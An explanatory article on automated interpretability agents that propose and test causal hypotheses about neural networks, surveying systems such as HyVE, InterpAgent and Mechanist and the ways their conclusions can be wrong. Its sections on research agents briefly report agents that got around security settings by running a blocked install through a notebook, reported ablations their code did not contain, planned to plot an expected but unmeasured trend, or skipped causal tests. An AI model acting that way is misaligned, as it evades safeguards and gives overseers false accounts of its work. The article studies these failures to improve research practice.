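# Automated interpretability pipelines that form and test causal hypotheses, and how their conclusions can be wrong

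## What these pipelines study and where they came from

Automated interpretability uses AI systems to study how other AI systems arrive at their outputs. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. The field exists because a language model's procedure comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and researchers then have to find out what procedure those numbers carry out.

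Explaining even one narrow behaviour of a small model by hand can occupy several people for a long time. An automated interpretability pipeline gives this work to a language model with tools, called the investigating agent, which studies a second model, called the target model. The agent proposes what some part of the target model does, runs an experiment to test the proposal, and then revises the proposal or stops. It then delivers an explanation in ordinary words, usually with the evidence for it.

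### Inside the target model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token that could come next a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. For each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads these numbers and adds its own output to them. An activation is any intermediate value the model computes for a particular input, such as what one layer adds to the stream.

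Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions by giving each earlier token a weight and copying information from those tokens. The head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons, simple units that each output a single number. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, for a total of 144.

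In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 Small performs one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit difference, which here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this form, with random names, places and objects, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

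A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out one task, that does roughly this with 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name occurred earlier and where. Induction heads, with help from previous token heads, produce the same signal by another route. At the final word "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Of the remaining two classes, negative name mover heads lower the right name's score, and backup name mover heads take over the copying if the regular name movers stop working.

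Heads and neurons are parts of the model's architecture, and they do not always correspond to single meanings. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of interpretation, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Researchers therefore also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is an SAE feature, and it often matches a recognisable concept. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Researchers can use either heads or SAE features to study the same task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the Mary-and-John prompts through the sparse features of GPT-2 Small instead of its heads.

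### Correlational and causal claims

Part of the evidence about the name mover heads is observational. On average, these heads place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more attention a head places on a name, the more strongly it writes in the direction of that name (correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). A claim such as "this head is active when the answer is Mary" is correlational, and could also be true of a head whose output the later layers don't use.

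To support the causal claim that changing the head changes the answer, a researcher has to change the head. Such a deliberate change to the model's internal state is called an intervention. In one common intervention, activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on the Mary-and-John sentence and records the logit difference. She then runs it on a sentence of the same shape with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice, and saves one head's activation. Finally, she runs the first sentence again, but replaces that head's activation with the saved one and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" shrinks, the answer depended on information the head carried.

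Wang and colleagues used a narrower version called path patching, which sends the foreign activation only along chosen routes. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads. When they patched the direct route from each head to the output, the logit difference fell sharply for three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, and rose sharply for two others, called negative name movers. Both classes attend to names in the same way, so a researcher who looked only at attention patterns could easily have grouped them together.

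Interventions can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated (removed the contribution of) all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Someone who had run only this ablation might well have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

The finished circuit is also incomplete. It kept 87% of the model's logit difference when every head outside it was knocked out, which is a good result. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently, by up to 3.09 points of logit difference, so the model must use parts that the circuit lacks. The MLP layers are also mostly unexplained, although the model fails at the task without those after the first layer. These gaps matter when an agent's answer "disagrees" with this circuit, which is the most famous worked example in the field.

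### From labelling neurons to running experiments

Automation began with single neurons. In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. According to the summary in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), an "explainer" model receives a sequence of tokens with a neuron's activation on each, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron. A language model then uses that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. EleutherAI points out that this score favours explanations that are too broad. If a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" still covers nearly all the text that activates the feature, and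 its false positives lower the score only slightly.

OpenAI, where the group worked, published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or higher, and the vast majority scored poorly. This procedure is one-shot labelling, in which people choose the experimental outputs in advance and a language model turns them into an explanation in a single pass. It is easy to repeat across a whole model, but it doesn't test what a neuron does. OpenAI conceded that even high-scoring explanations were "simply describing a correlation". A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and its activations would look the same either way.

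*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron is active on all the text that mentions the concept in its label, and only on that text. It also tested whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. The paper found that even the most confident GPT-4 explanations had high error rates on the first test and "little to no causal efficacy" on the second, so a high simulation score is weak evidence about mechanism.

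Other researchers automated causal testing without generating verbal explanations. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how people usually find a circuit. They choose a behaviour with prompts and a metric, decide what will count as a component, and then patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step. It treats the model as a graph in which components are nodes and connections are edges. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the activation on each edge with one from a prompt where the task is absent. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

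Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. Its results depended heavily on the threshold and metric, and on the Mary-and-John task it recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds.

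ACDC locates a circuit but does not explain it. A list of 68 edges shows a researcher which connections matter, but someone still has to come up with and test an explanation of what a component does, such as "this head detects that a name has occurred twice." Three years later, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division of labor, with software increasingly locating circuits and people still doing most of the explaining. Investigating agents are meant to take on that explanatory work.

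An agent goes beyond one-shot labelling by using each result to choose its next experiment. An early example is the Automated Interpretability Agent in *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of over 2,000 constructed functions. One function returns the capital of any country unless the country is in South America. The agent could not see the code. It chose inputs, read the outputs and revised its description until it judged the description good enough. This approach beat methods that used inputs chosen in advance, but the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

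In 2024 the same group moved from constructed functions to trained vision models with MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) claims that MAIA is the first multimodal agent with tools for interpreting deep networks, which is narrower than the claim people sometimes make that it was the first agent to design its own interpretability experiments. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, writes short Python programs that call these tools. It can fetch the 15 images that activate a neuron most, have another model generate new images, or edit an existing one (such as by adding antelope horns to a horse) and check how the neuron responds. These interventions change the input image, so they show what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the model's output. Rott Shaham and colleagues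 also found that MAIA needed human supervision because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from small samples.

Later work has kept this design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) built on MAIA's tools and let the agent write code more freely. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. For language models, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) combined finding and explaining SAE features in one loop, and reported consistent improvements over one-shot labelling.

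Agents have since studied the Mary-and-John circuit itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), people supply the list of heads, and Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, works out what each head does. In every round, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments, such as activation patching. It also writes its own prompts. To test whether one head depended on verbs of giving, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to".

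Haklay and colleagues compared this loop with a one-shot system that received a fixed batch of the same kinds of results. The two matched the published explanations about equally well. This differs from the gains reported for SAE features, though the results do not necessarily conflict, because the tasks and grading were different. Still, the comparison shows that freedom to experiment does not guarantee a better explanation.

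By late 2025, searching for a circuit in a model no longer required a specialised system. In a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) observed that general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code will do it if asked. In his view, the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Some agents, for example, reported ablations that their code did not contain. Newer systems automate more of the work. *Mechanist* (2026) has separate agents for hypotheses, experiments, verification and iteration, and draws on a library of 32 interpretability methods.

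### Ground truth and wrong conclusions

Researchers need ground truth to tell whether an explanation is wrong. Ground truth is the correct explanation, known independently of the investigation because someone built the mechanism or trained a model to use it. Rott Shaham and colleagues made 85 artificial vision neurons to provide ground truth, including one that responds to a dog only if a leash is also in the picture. Khan and colleagues used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short, readable programs.

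The indirect-object identification (IOI) circuit does not meet this definition, because it is a careful human explanation of a model that nobody designed. Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits of this kind are "not 100% reliable" as a standard. The circuit is also so well known that an agent may reproduce it from its training data, so Khan and colleagues left the two IOI tasks out of their benchmark.

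An unfamiliar model is a target model whose mechanisms nobody has established independently. Nearly every language model in use is unfamiliar in this sense.

A confident incorrect conclusion is an incorrect explanation of the target model that the agent reports as supported, not as a guess. Suppose an agent ablates the name movers in GPT-2 Small, sees the 5% drop, and reports that these heads contribute almost nothing to the choice of "Mary". The number is correct, but the conclusion is false because the heads do the copying whenever they are intact. A reviewer can catch this error in GPT-2 Small by looking up the backup heads, but in an unfamiliar model the reviewer would have to think of backup heads and search for them.

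## How the loop of hypothesis, experiment and revision is built

An agent that ablates the name movers and sees a 5% drop can still reach the right answer if it asks what else could explain so small a number, and then looks for heads that compensate. Whether it does so depends on the language model, but also on the loop that people build around the model: the instructions, tools and limits that determine what happens before the agent reports a conclusion. In outline, the loop is:

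```
given: target model, component, example inputs, budget
observe the component on the example inputs; start a record
repeat:
    propose rival hypotheses that fit the record
    derive a prediction on which the rivals disagree
    intervene on the component and measure the output
    judge each hypothesis against its prediction; add to the record
    revise or drop the hypotheses that failed
until a stopping rule is met
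report the surviving hypothesis, its evidence and the record
```

Khan and colleagues give a simple example of one pass through the loop, from their system HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). The target model is a two-layer transformer that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. The agent observes that the first MLP layer's output differs in size between "x" and other tokens, and proposes that this layer detects "x". It then plans to swap the layer's activations between "x" tokens and other tokens, and predicts that the model will treat each patched token as the other kind.

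The prediction matters because it can distinguish the hypothesis that the layer detects "x" from a rival hypothesis, that the layer stores a running count of the "x" tokens. Suppose the agent replaces the activation at the "x" in c, x, a with one from a sequence that has no "x". If the layer detects "x", the rest of the model no longer receives any sign of one, and the outputs should become 0, 0, 0. If the layer stores a count at each position, the count at the third position is still intact, so the outputs should become 0, 0, 1/3. Setting the layer to zero everywhere would damage the outputs under both hypotheses, so it would not help the agent choose between them.

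Four recent systems implement this loop in different ways, and each leaves out or weakens at least one of its steps.

### Explaining one component at a time

The circuit agent that Haklay and colleagues tested on the Mary-and-John heads works on one head or MLP layer at a time. It starts with 20 prompts for the task. For ten of them, it also receives attention patterns and the output of the logit lens, a tool that converts an intermediate state into scores for the next token, as if the model stopped computing there. In each round, the agent forms hypotheses and requests experiments, giving a reason for each experiment. Separate software runs the experiments and returns the numbers. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, with 6,382 calls in all.

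The agent's instructions require activation patching, because attention patterns and the logit lens provide only correlational evidence. They also explain how to interpret the results. If patching lowers the probability of the correct token, the component was helping, and if patching raises it, the component was interfering. If nothing changes, either the component has no influence on that token or the two prompts gave it the same relevant information. The instructions advise trying several prompts to tell these apart. But they omit a third possibility, that another component compensated, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small did. An agent could therefore follow the instructions carefully and still dismiss a component that matters.

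After the agent has described every component, Claude Opus 4.1 groups the descriptions by function. It runs no new experiments at this stage, so a mistake about one head can carry over into the account of the whole circuit.

HyVE also takes a list of components from people and studies them one by one, but it separates the steps more strictly. The agent first writes an observation plan that includes the pattern it expects to find, then writes and runs Python code and summarises the results. Next it proposes a single hypothesis. Before testing it, the agent writes a validation plan that states the prediction, the activations to change, and which result would support or refute the hypothesis. After running the code, it must label the hypothesis "supported" or "refuted". A refuted hypothesis goes back into the agent's context so that the next one can account for the failure.

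HyVE's benchmark sorts components into five roles, such as "indicator" and "aggregator". The agent sees these labels only after it has studied all the components. Khan and colleagues withhold them because an agent that knew them might look for whichever one fit best, and no such list exists for an ordinary model. The agent also gets no description of the overall task and has to infer it from the components and a few example inputs and outputs.

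To test whether this structure helps, Khan and colleagues removed parts of it. HyVE described the overall task less accurately without either the observation stage or the validation loop, by 1 to 18 percentage points, with all four language models they tried. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell by 18 points when they removed observation and by 10 when they removed validation.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the same Claude model but without the prescribed steps. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but when they read through its work, they found that it had intervened on the target model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it had relied on observation alone, and in four it had guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. A prescribed loop can thus make causal testing more regular even when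 the final answers look no better.

### Finding a feature before explaining it

Both of these agents need someone to tell them which components to study. This is a serious limitation for SAE features, since a single layer can have many thousands. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* addresses it with InterpAgent, in which a supervising agent passes work between FeatureFinder, which looks for features related to a topic, and FeatureExplainer, which works out what a given feature responds to.

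FeatureFinder starts from prompts that people have sorted into categories, such as 500 prompts in each of several languages. It records how active every feature is on every prompt and groups prompts with similar activations. For each feature, it then tests statistically whether activations are higher in one group than in the rest, correcting for the large number of features tested. It discards features with small differences, and a language model screens the rest for relevance. Most of the selection depends on this screening, because many features pass the statistical stage. The language model kept 18 of the 2,453 features that passed for the Romance languages, and six of the 3,394 that passed for the Semitic languages.

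The grouping step also seems sensitive to the amount of data. With 20 languages and 500 prompts per language, the groups matched the real languages with a score of 0.315, where random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. A smaller run with 17 languages and 200 prompts per language scored about 0.03, and the paper attributes the drop to the smaller sample.

FeatureExplainer begins with one or more candidate explanations, which can come from the user, from an existing label or from the texts that activate the feature most. For each candidate it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs all 24 through the target model and scores the candidate in seven ways. One of the scores is Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations on the two sets divided by their pooled standard deviation:

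d = (mean on predicted positives − mean on controls) / pooled standard deviation

Another is detection F1, for which a language model reads the explanation and guesses which texts activate the feature. Precision (P) is the share of its "yes" guesses that are right, recall (R) is the share of activating texts that it finds, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The remaining scores are a significance test on the activations, a measure of textual similarity, and three more judgements by a language model. FeatureExplainer ranks the candidates on each score and averages each candidate's seven ranks. It then revises the leading candidates to address the weaknesses where they did worst.

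To compute "fuzzing", one of the seven scores, the system highlights one or two random tokens in an activating text and asks a language model whether, according to the explanation, those tokens caused the activation. Every "yes" raises the score, even though the tokens were random, so a vague explanation that could apply to almost any word may do well.

The loop can still correct a poor label. One feature had the label "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". FeatureExplainer's revisions all added that the text was informal French. For another feature, an explanation about computer code and one about medical research scored nearly the same. The system then marked the feature as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and reported both.

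The paper's main evidence for the loop is a comparison with one-shot labels. A language model wrote a baseline label for each feature, then revised it up to four times. A revision ranked first for 63.5% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet.

This comparison favours the loop, because one baseline is compared with as many as four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would score highest 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and the result for GPT-4o mini is well below it. In the largest run, on 1,500 features, GPT-4o mini's baseline scored highest 39.1% of the time, more than twice as often as the revision from any single round. The chance figure would be lower if the revisions were near copies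 of one another, so revision may still improve the explanations, but only a direct comparison between the baseline and the final revision would measure the gain.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent in the SPAR research programme. They compared it more directly with Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot labelling software, and found no gain. On 27 features from the model Gemma-2-2B, their agent's explanations scored 81.6% on average, and Delphi's scored 83.8%.

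FeatureExplainer can also steer, that is, add a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's hidden state while it generates text. Steering with a feature for Spanish language and culture changed the target model's continuation of "Hello, my name is" from Michael at the University of Iowa to Carlos at the University of Costa Rica. In another case, steering against a feature that FeatureFinder had linked to explosives made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but did not weaken its refusal of an unrelated illicit request. Steering is optional, however, and by default does not affect the ranking, so an explanation can rank first without any evidence that the feature affects the output.

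FeatureFinder also works on ordinary neurons. In a small transformer trained on Python code, it found two of the four neurons that researchers had previously identified by hand as involved in closing quotation marks. The paper describes the two misses as expected, because one neuron responds to both kinds of quotation mark and so does not distinguish them, and the other acts at a place FeatureFinder did not measure. The automated search took under two minutes, compared with about a day for the manual analysis. Explaining a feature with InterpAgent and GPT-4o mini took 13 model calls and cost about $0.006, compared with one call and $0.0002 for a one-shot label.

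### Separate agents or an open notebook

*Mechanist* begins with a research topic instead of a component or feature. An orchestrating program runs four agents in turn. The hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, organised by subject, setting and method. It can also search 43 million papers from 26 fields. In one case study, psychological research on how people track others' beliefs suggested which of a language model's behaviours to compare.

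The experiment agent turns each hypothesis into a plan with data, models, methods and metrics, and tries the code on a small scale before the full run. Each of the system's 32 methods, grouped into eleven families, has working code and notes on how it tends to fail and what to try instead. The verification agent then checks that the reported results come from experiments that were actually run. If a conclusion has support, this agent tests it again with other methods, datasets or models. Results that fail go to the iteration agent, which uses the verification agent's comments and a separate review by GPT-5.4 to decide whether to change the hypothesis or the experiment.

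The division helps locate the source of a failure. If an intervention has no effect, the cause may be a false hypothesis or a bug in the code, and each needs a different fix. HyVE can retry code that crashes, but it has no separate check for code that runs but measures the wrong thing.

*Mechanist* can run without people, but the paper recommends that people set the goals and the criteria for success to help keep the findings reliable.

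*You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a much looser arrangement, in which an agent called Scribe decides what to try. Scribe works in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code, results and notes with a running Python session. A model loaded at the start stays in memory, so after an error the agent can rerun a few lines instead of starting again. In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe a genomics model called Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. Scribe found a feature that tracks ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in the Evo 2 paper.

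This freedom has drawbacks. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered a notebook but chose a fixed set of tools because separate tool calls were cheaper and left easier-to-read transcripts. Their agent still cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Goodfire also warns that a coding agent can use a notebook to get around its security settings. Some of Goodfire's agents, when blocked from installing software in the normal way, ran the same command through the notebook.

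### Where wrong hypotheses enter and survive

The table compares the four structured systems on five choices that every such loop has to make.

| Design choice | Haklay and colleagues' agent | HyVE | InterpAgent | *Mechanist* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of hypotheses | Attention patterns, logit lens and earlier results | Observations, task examples and refuted claims | User's suggestion, existing label or most activating texts | User's topic and two research databases |
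| Rival hypotheses | Three to five per round, one final answer | One at a time | Several, ranked together | No dedicated stage for comparing rivals |
| Prediction fixed in advance | Purpose of each experiment only | Results that would support or refute the claim | Prompts that should and should not activate the feature | Metrics, which later revisions can change |
| Judge | The investigating agent | The investigating agent | Seven scores, four of them from a language model | Verification agent, then GPT-5.4 |
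| End of the run | Agent declares a final hypothesis | A supported claim, or three failed rounds | A stable leader, or a fixed budget | A reliable and robust result, or no revisions left |

A loop can only test the hypotheses that a person or model proposes. The two circuit agents draw partly on what their language models learned in training. This helps them think of possible mechanisms, but Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the Mary-and-John circuit without running any experiment, so its hypotheses about that circuit may have come from memory.

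The texts that activate a feature most strongly can bias InterpAgent's hypotheses. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that these texts often seem to follow a clean pattern, while the weaker activations, more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier. An agent that relies on the strongest examples will therefore tend to describe a feature as tidier than it is. InterpAgent also has instructions to abandon a feature if a language model decides it is unrelated to the topics under study. This saves money but can discard a feature whose real role is unexpected.

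A research database widens the range of hypotheses without making them more likely to be true. *Mechanist* tested the value of its database by measuring how much the hypotheses varied in meaning, and found less variety when the hypothesis agent worked without it. This test didn't measure whether the hypotheses were true, and varied hypotheses can all be wrong. A language model extracted each study's topic, methods and findings for the database. People who checked 100 of these records judged just over 90% of them accurate, so some hypotheses will rest on a misreading of earlier research.

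Once a pipeline has a plausible hypothesis, it may fail to consider alternatives. HyVE accepts the first claim that passes its test. Suppose an agent ablates a head and the model's preference for "Mary" falls. The head could be copying "Mary" or suppressing "John", and the result fits both explanations equally well. If the agent has thought only of copying, the result will seem to confirm it.

Haklay and colleagues' agent is better protected, because it must write several hypotheses each time new results arrive and design experiments to choose among them. But it is also told to produce one unified hypothesis that covers most of the prompts. If a head does different jobs on different inputs, the agent may describe only its most common job, or give a description so general that it covers everything. InterpAgent avoids this because it can report more than one explanation, but its candidates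 are not always distinct. The four revisions for the French feature were close to paraphrases, so ranking them could show only which wording scored best.

### Predictions and judges

If an agent decides what a result means only after seeing it, it can make almost any result fit its hypothesis. Haklay and colleagues' agent states the purpose of each experiment, but it doesn't have to say which result would count against a hypothesis. For example, if it expects a head to copy names but patching the head barely affects the output, it can keep the failed hypothesis by concluding that the head copies names only on certain prompts.

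HyVE's written plan makes this harder, provided the plan tests the whole claim. One of its target models detects words typical of spam. An agent proposed that an MLP layer did this by combining information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the layer at the spam words, remove one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the layer matters for spam detection, but not whether it combines information from earlier tokens. The agent would then report the full claim as supported after testing half of it. Such gaps were not rare. People rated the plans for 17 components from 0 to 2 on whether they would test the hypothesis, and the averages ranged from 0.71 for the weakest language model to 1.71 for the strongest.

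InterpAgent fixes its predictions by writing the 24 prompts before it sees the activations. This clearly tests when a feature is active, which is a narrower question than what the feature does. *Mechanist* also chooses its metrics before each run, but its iteration agent can send the experiment back for a new design after a failure. Redesigning the experiment is reasonable if the first metric was faulty, but it also lets the system keep changing the test until the hypothesis passes.

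Judging the results can introduce further errors. In both circuit agents, the same model proposes the hypothesis and decides whether it survived, so one mistake about what an experiment measures can affect both the design and the verdict. HyVE gives the agent five attempts to get its code working at each stage, then requires it to conclude that the hypothesis was either supported or refuted, even if the experiment never ran properly. With GPT-5.4, nearly half of all code executions ended in an error.

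An agent that revises its explanations to raise a numerical score can make them worse, even though such scores seem more objective. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a steering tool because about 15% of the features they examined were better explained by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. The agent seldom used the tool, because what it learned from steering did not improve its scores. As they revised its instructions, its explanations increasingly resembled those of the one-shot system. They then asked interpretability researchers to write explanations with the help of prompt tests and steering, and these explanations scored only 67.6% on average. One correctly described a feature as predicting an upcoming word related to applications, but it scored 55% on detection, while a one-shot label that described only the input scored 85.5%.

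Using a different model as judge removes some of the overlap. Goodfire reports that GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code by reading the transcript. *Mechanist* gets a similar benefit from its GPT-5.4 review. Its verification agent is less independent than it appears, because all four agents in the published case studies ran on Claude Opus 4.7. A separate context keeps it from simply continuing the experiment agent's reasoning, but both agents may have the same gaps in knowledge.

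### When to stop

Goodfire points out that research has no equivalent of the tests a programmer can use to decide when code is finished, so an agent has to judge when an experiment is complete, when to accept a negative result and when a result is too good to be true. In Goodfire's experience, agents make these judgements too optimistically. Some treated an obvious bug as a breakthrough because it produced 100% accuracy. One agent that could not download a dataset planned to draw a figure with the trend it expected to find.

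The simplest stopping rule is to let the agent decide, as Haklay and colleagues do. Their run ends when the agent gives a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. Under this rule, the agent can stop at the first explanation that sounds complete.

HyVE's limit of three hypotheses per component prevents endless searching, but repeated attempts bring a statistical problem. The false-pass rate of a test is the share of wrong explanations that it lets through. Suppose this rate is 20%, and an agent tries up to three wrong hypotheses, stopping at the first one that passes. If the tests err independently, the chance that the agent ends up with a false claim marked "supported" is:

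1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.488

A test that is wrong one time in five leads to a wrong conclusion in nearly half of these runs. The 20% is only an illustration, but the chance of a wrong conclusion rises with every extra attempt, and with each revision that *Mechanist* allows. One remedy is to retest the final hypothesis on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

If all three hypotheses fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation of the component and moves on. It later gives the component a role label like any other. This is harmless as long as the explanation stays marked as tentative, because otherwise readers can't tell a hypothesis that failed its test from one that passed.

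InterpAgent stops early if the same explanation stays ranked first, its average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new control prompts expose no further false positives. These conditions detect when the search has stopped making progress, which can happen because the explanation is right or because the language model fails to generate a better one. The same model writes the control prompts, so a case it fails to generate will be missing from both the explanation and the test.

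Agents can also go on for too long. In several of Parkhamchuk and Payne's runs, the agent found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. In another, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%, without investigating further. A system can limit this damage by returning the best explanation in its record instead of the latest, if it can reliably tell which is best.

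### Memory and audit trails

That remedy requires a good record, and an agent's own memory is unreliable. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's longer runs, which used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, the agent lost track of important early findings, and its final explanation tended to reflect what it had seen most recently. They gave the agent one tool to save observations and another to retrieve them before writing its conclusion, which consistently improved the explanations.

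*Mechanist* stores its memory in files. Each agent works in its own context and passes on its plans, results and checks in writing, so a run can resume after an interruption. A longer-term file keeps established findings and open questions from one project to the next. The weakness is that the verification agent cannot learn of a doubt that the experiment agent doesn't write down.

The same files can serve as an audit trail, from which another person can reconstruct how the agent reached its conclusion. InterpAgent saves every hypothesis with its test prompts, activations and scores, so a reviewer can count how many explanations failed before one passed, and weigh the successful one accordingly. InterpAgent also saves a file when it rejects a feature as off-topic, but an optional setting deletes the feature from the results tables. Someone who read only those tables would then not know that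 the agent had considered it.

Goodfire prefers notebooks to ordinary scripts partly because a notebook keeps the code next to its output. Agents that worked with scripts tended to leave many near-identical files, with names such as "run_analysis_new" and "run_analysis_fixed_parallel", and it was hard to tell which had produced a given result. Goodfire also runs "critic" agents, some of which review finished experiments while others watch for shortcuts during the work.

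A record is useful only if someone reads it. Khan and colleagues inspected the runs and found that Claude Code had skipped the causal test in half of its cases, which its task accuracy did not reveal. According to Goodfire, human checking is now the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run. Goodfire sometimes sets several agents to work on the same question and treats agreement among them as a form of replication. This guards against a bug in one agent's work, but agents built on the same language model, with the same tools and instructions, can also agree because they make the same mistake.

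## What the causal experiments measure and when they mislead

Several agents can also agree because they all misread the same kind of experiment. Their causal claims rest on patching, ablation and steering, each of which measures how the output responds to one particular change inside the target model. The agents usually conclude something broader, so an explanation can be false even when the code runs correctly and the measurement is right.

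### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching needs two prompts. In the clean prompt John gives the drink, so the right answer is "Mary". In the counterfactual prompt Mary gives it, so the right answer is "John". On both prompts the researcher measures the same quantity, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". She then places one component's clean activation in the counterfactual run. The normalised patching effect is:

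effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

Suppose the score difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the counterfactual run and 2.0 after the patch. Then:

effect = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

The patch moved the output three quarters of the way from the counterfactual result to the clean one. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The effect can also exceed 1, or fall below 0 if the patch pushes the output further towards "John". It doesn't measure what fraction of the result the component is responsible for, because two heads that can each supply the name alone could both score close to 1.

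Haklay and colleagues have their agent patch in the other direction, placing the counterfactual activation in the clean run. The two directions can give different results. Suppose the model answers "Mary" if either of two heads supplies the name. Placing one head's clean activation in the counterfactual run then restores the answer, but corrupting one head in the clean run does nothing, because the other still supplies the name. If the model needs both heads, restoring one does nothing, but corrupting one removes the answer. An agent that patches in only one direction can therefore overlook important heads in one of these cases.

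The effect also depends on how the two prompts differ. In the example, only the giver changes. If the names and the place changed too, the same 0.75 could reflect any of those changes. The one-shot system that Haklay and colleagues used for comparison drew its counterfactual prompts at random from the task's dataset. Their agent writes its own prompt pairs, so it can change one thing at a time.

Ablation has three common forms. If a(x) is the component's activation on input x:

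- zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0
- mean ablation replaces a(x) with the average of a over a reference set of inputs
- resample ablation replaces a(x) with a(x′), the activation on another input x′

Resample ablation is the same operation as patching, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses the terms interchangeably. Zero ablation and mean ablation can give quite different results. Suppose a head adds about 5.0 to the residual stream along some direction on every prompt, and another 0.2 when John is the giver. Later layers may have come to depend on the constant 5.0. Zero ablation removes both amounts, whereas mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation. A large drop after zero ablation may therefore come entirely from losing the constant, rather than from losing information about who gave the drink.

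The formula for steering is simpler:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the hidden state, d is the direction and α sets the strength. The direction can come from an SAE feature or from a difference between two averages, such as the mean state on sentences about kings minus the mean state on sentences about queens. Steering tests whether the model responds to a direction, which is weaker than showing that the model uses that direction when it isn't being steered.

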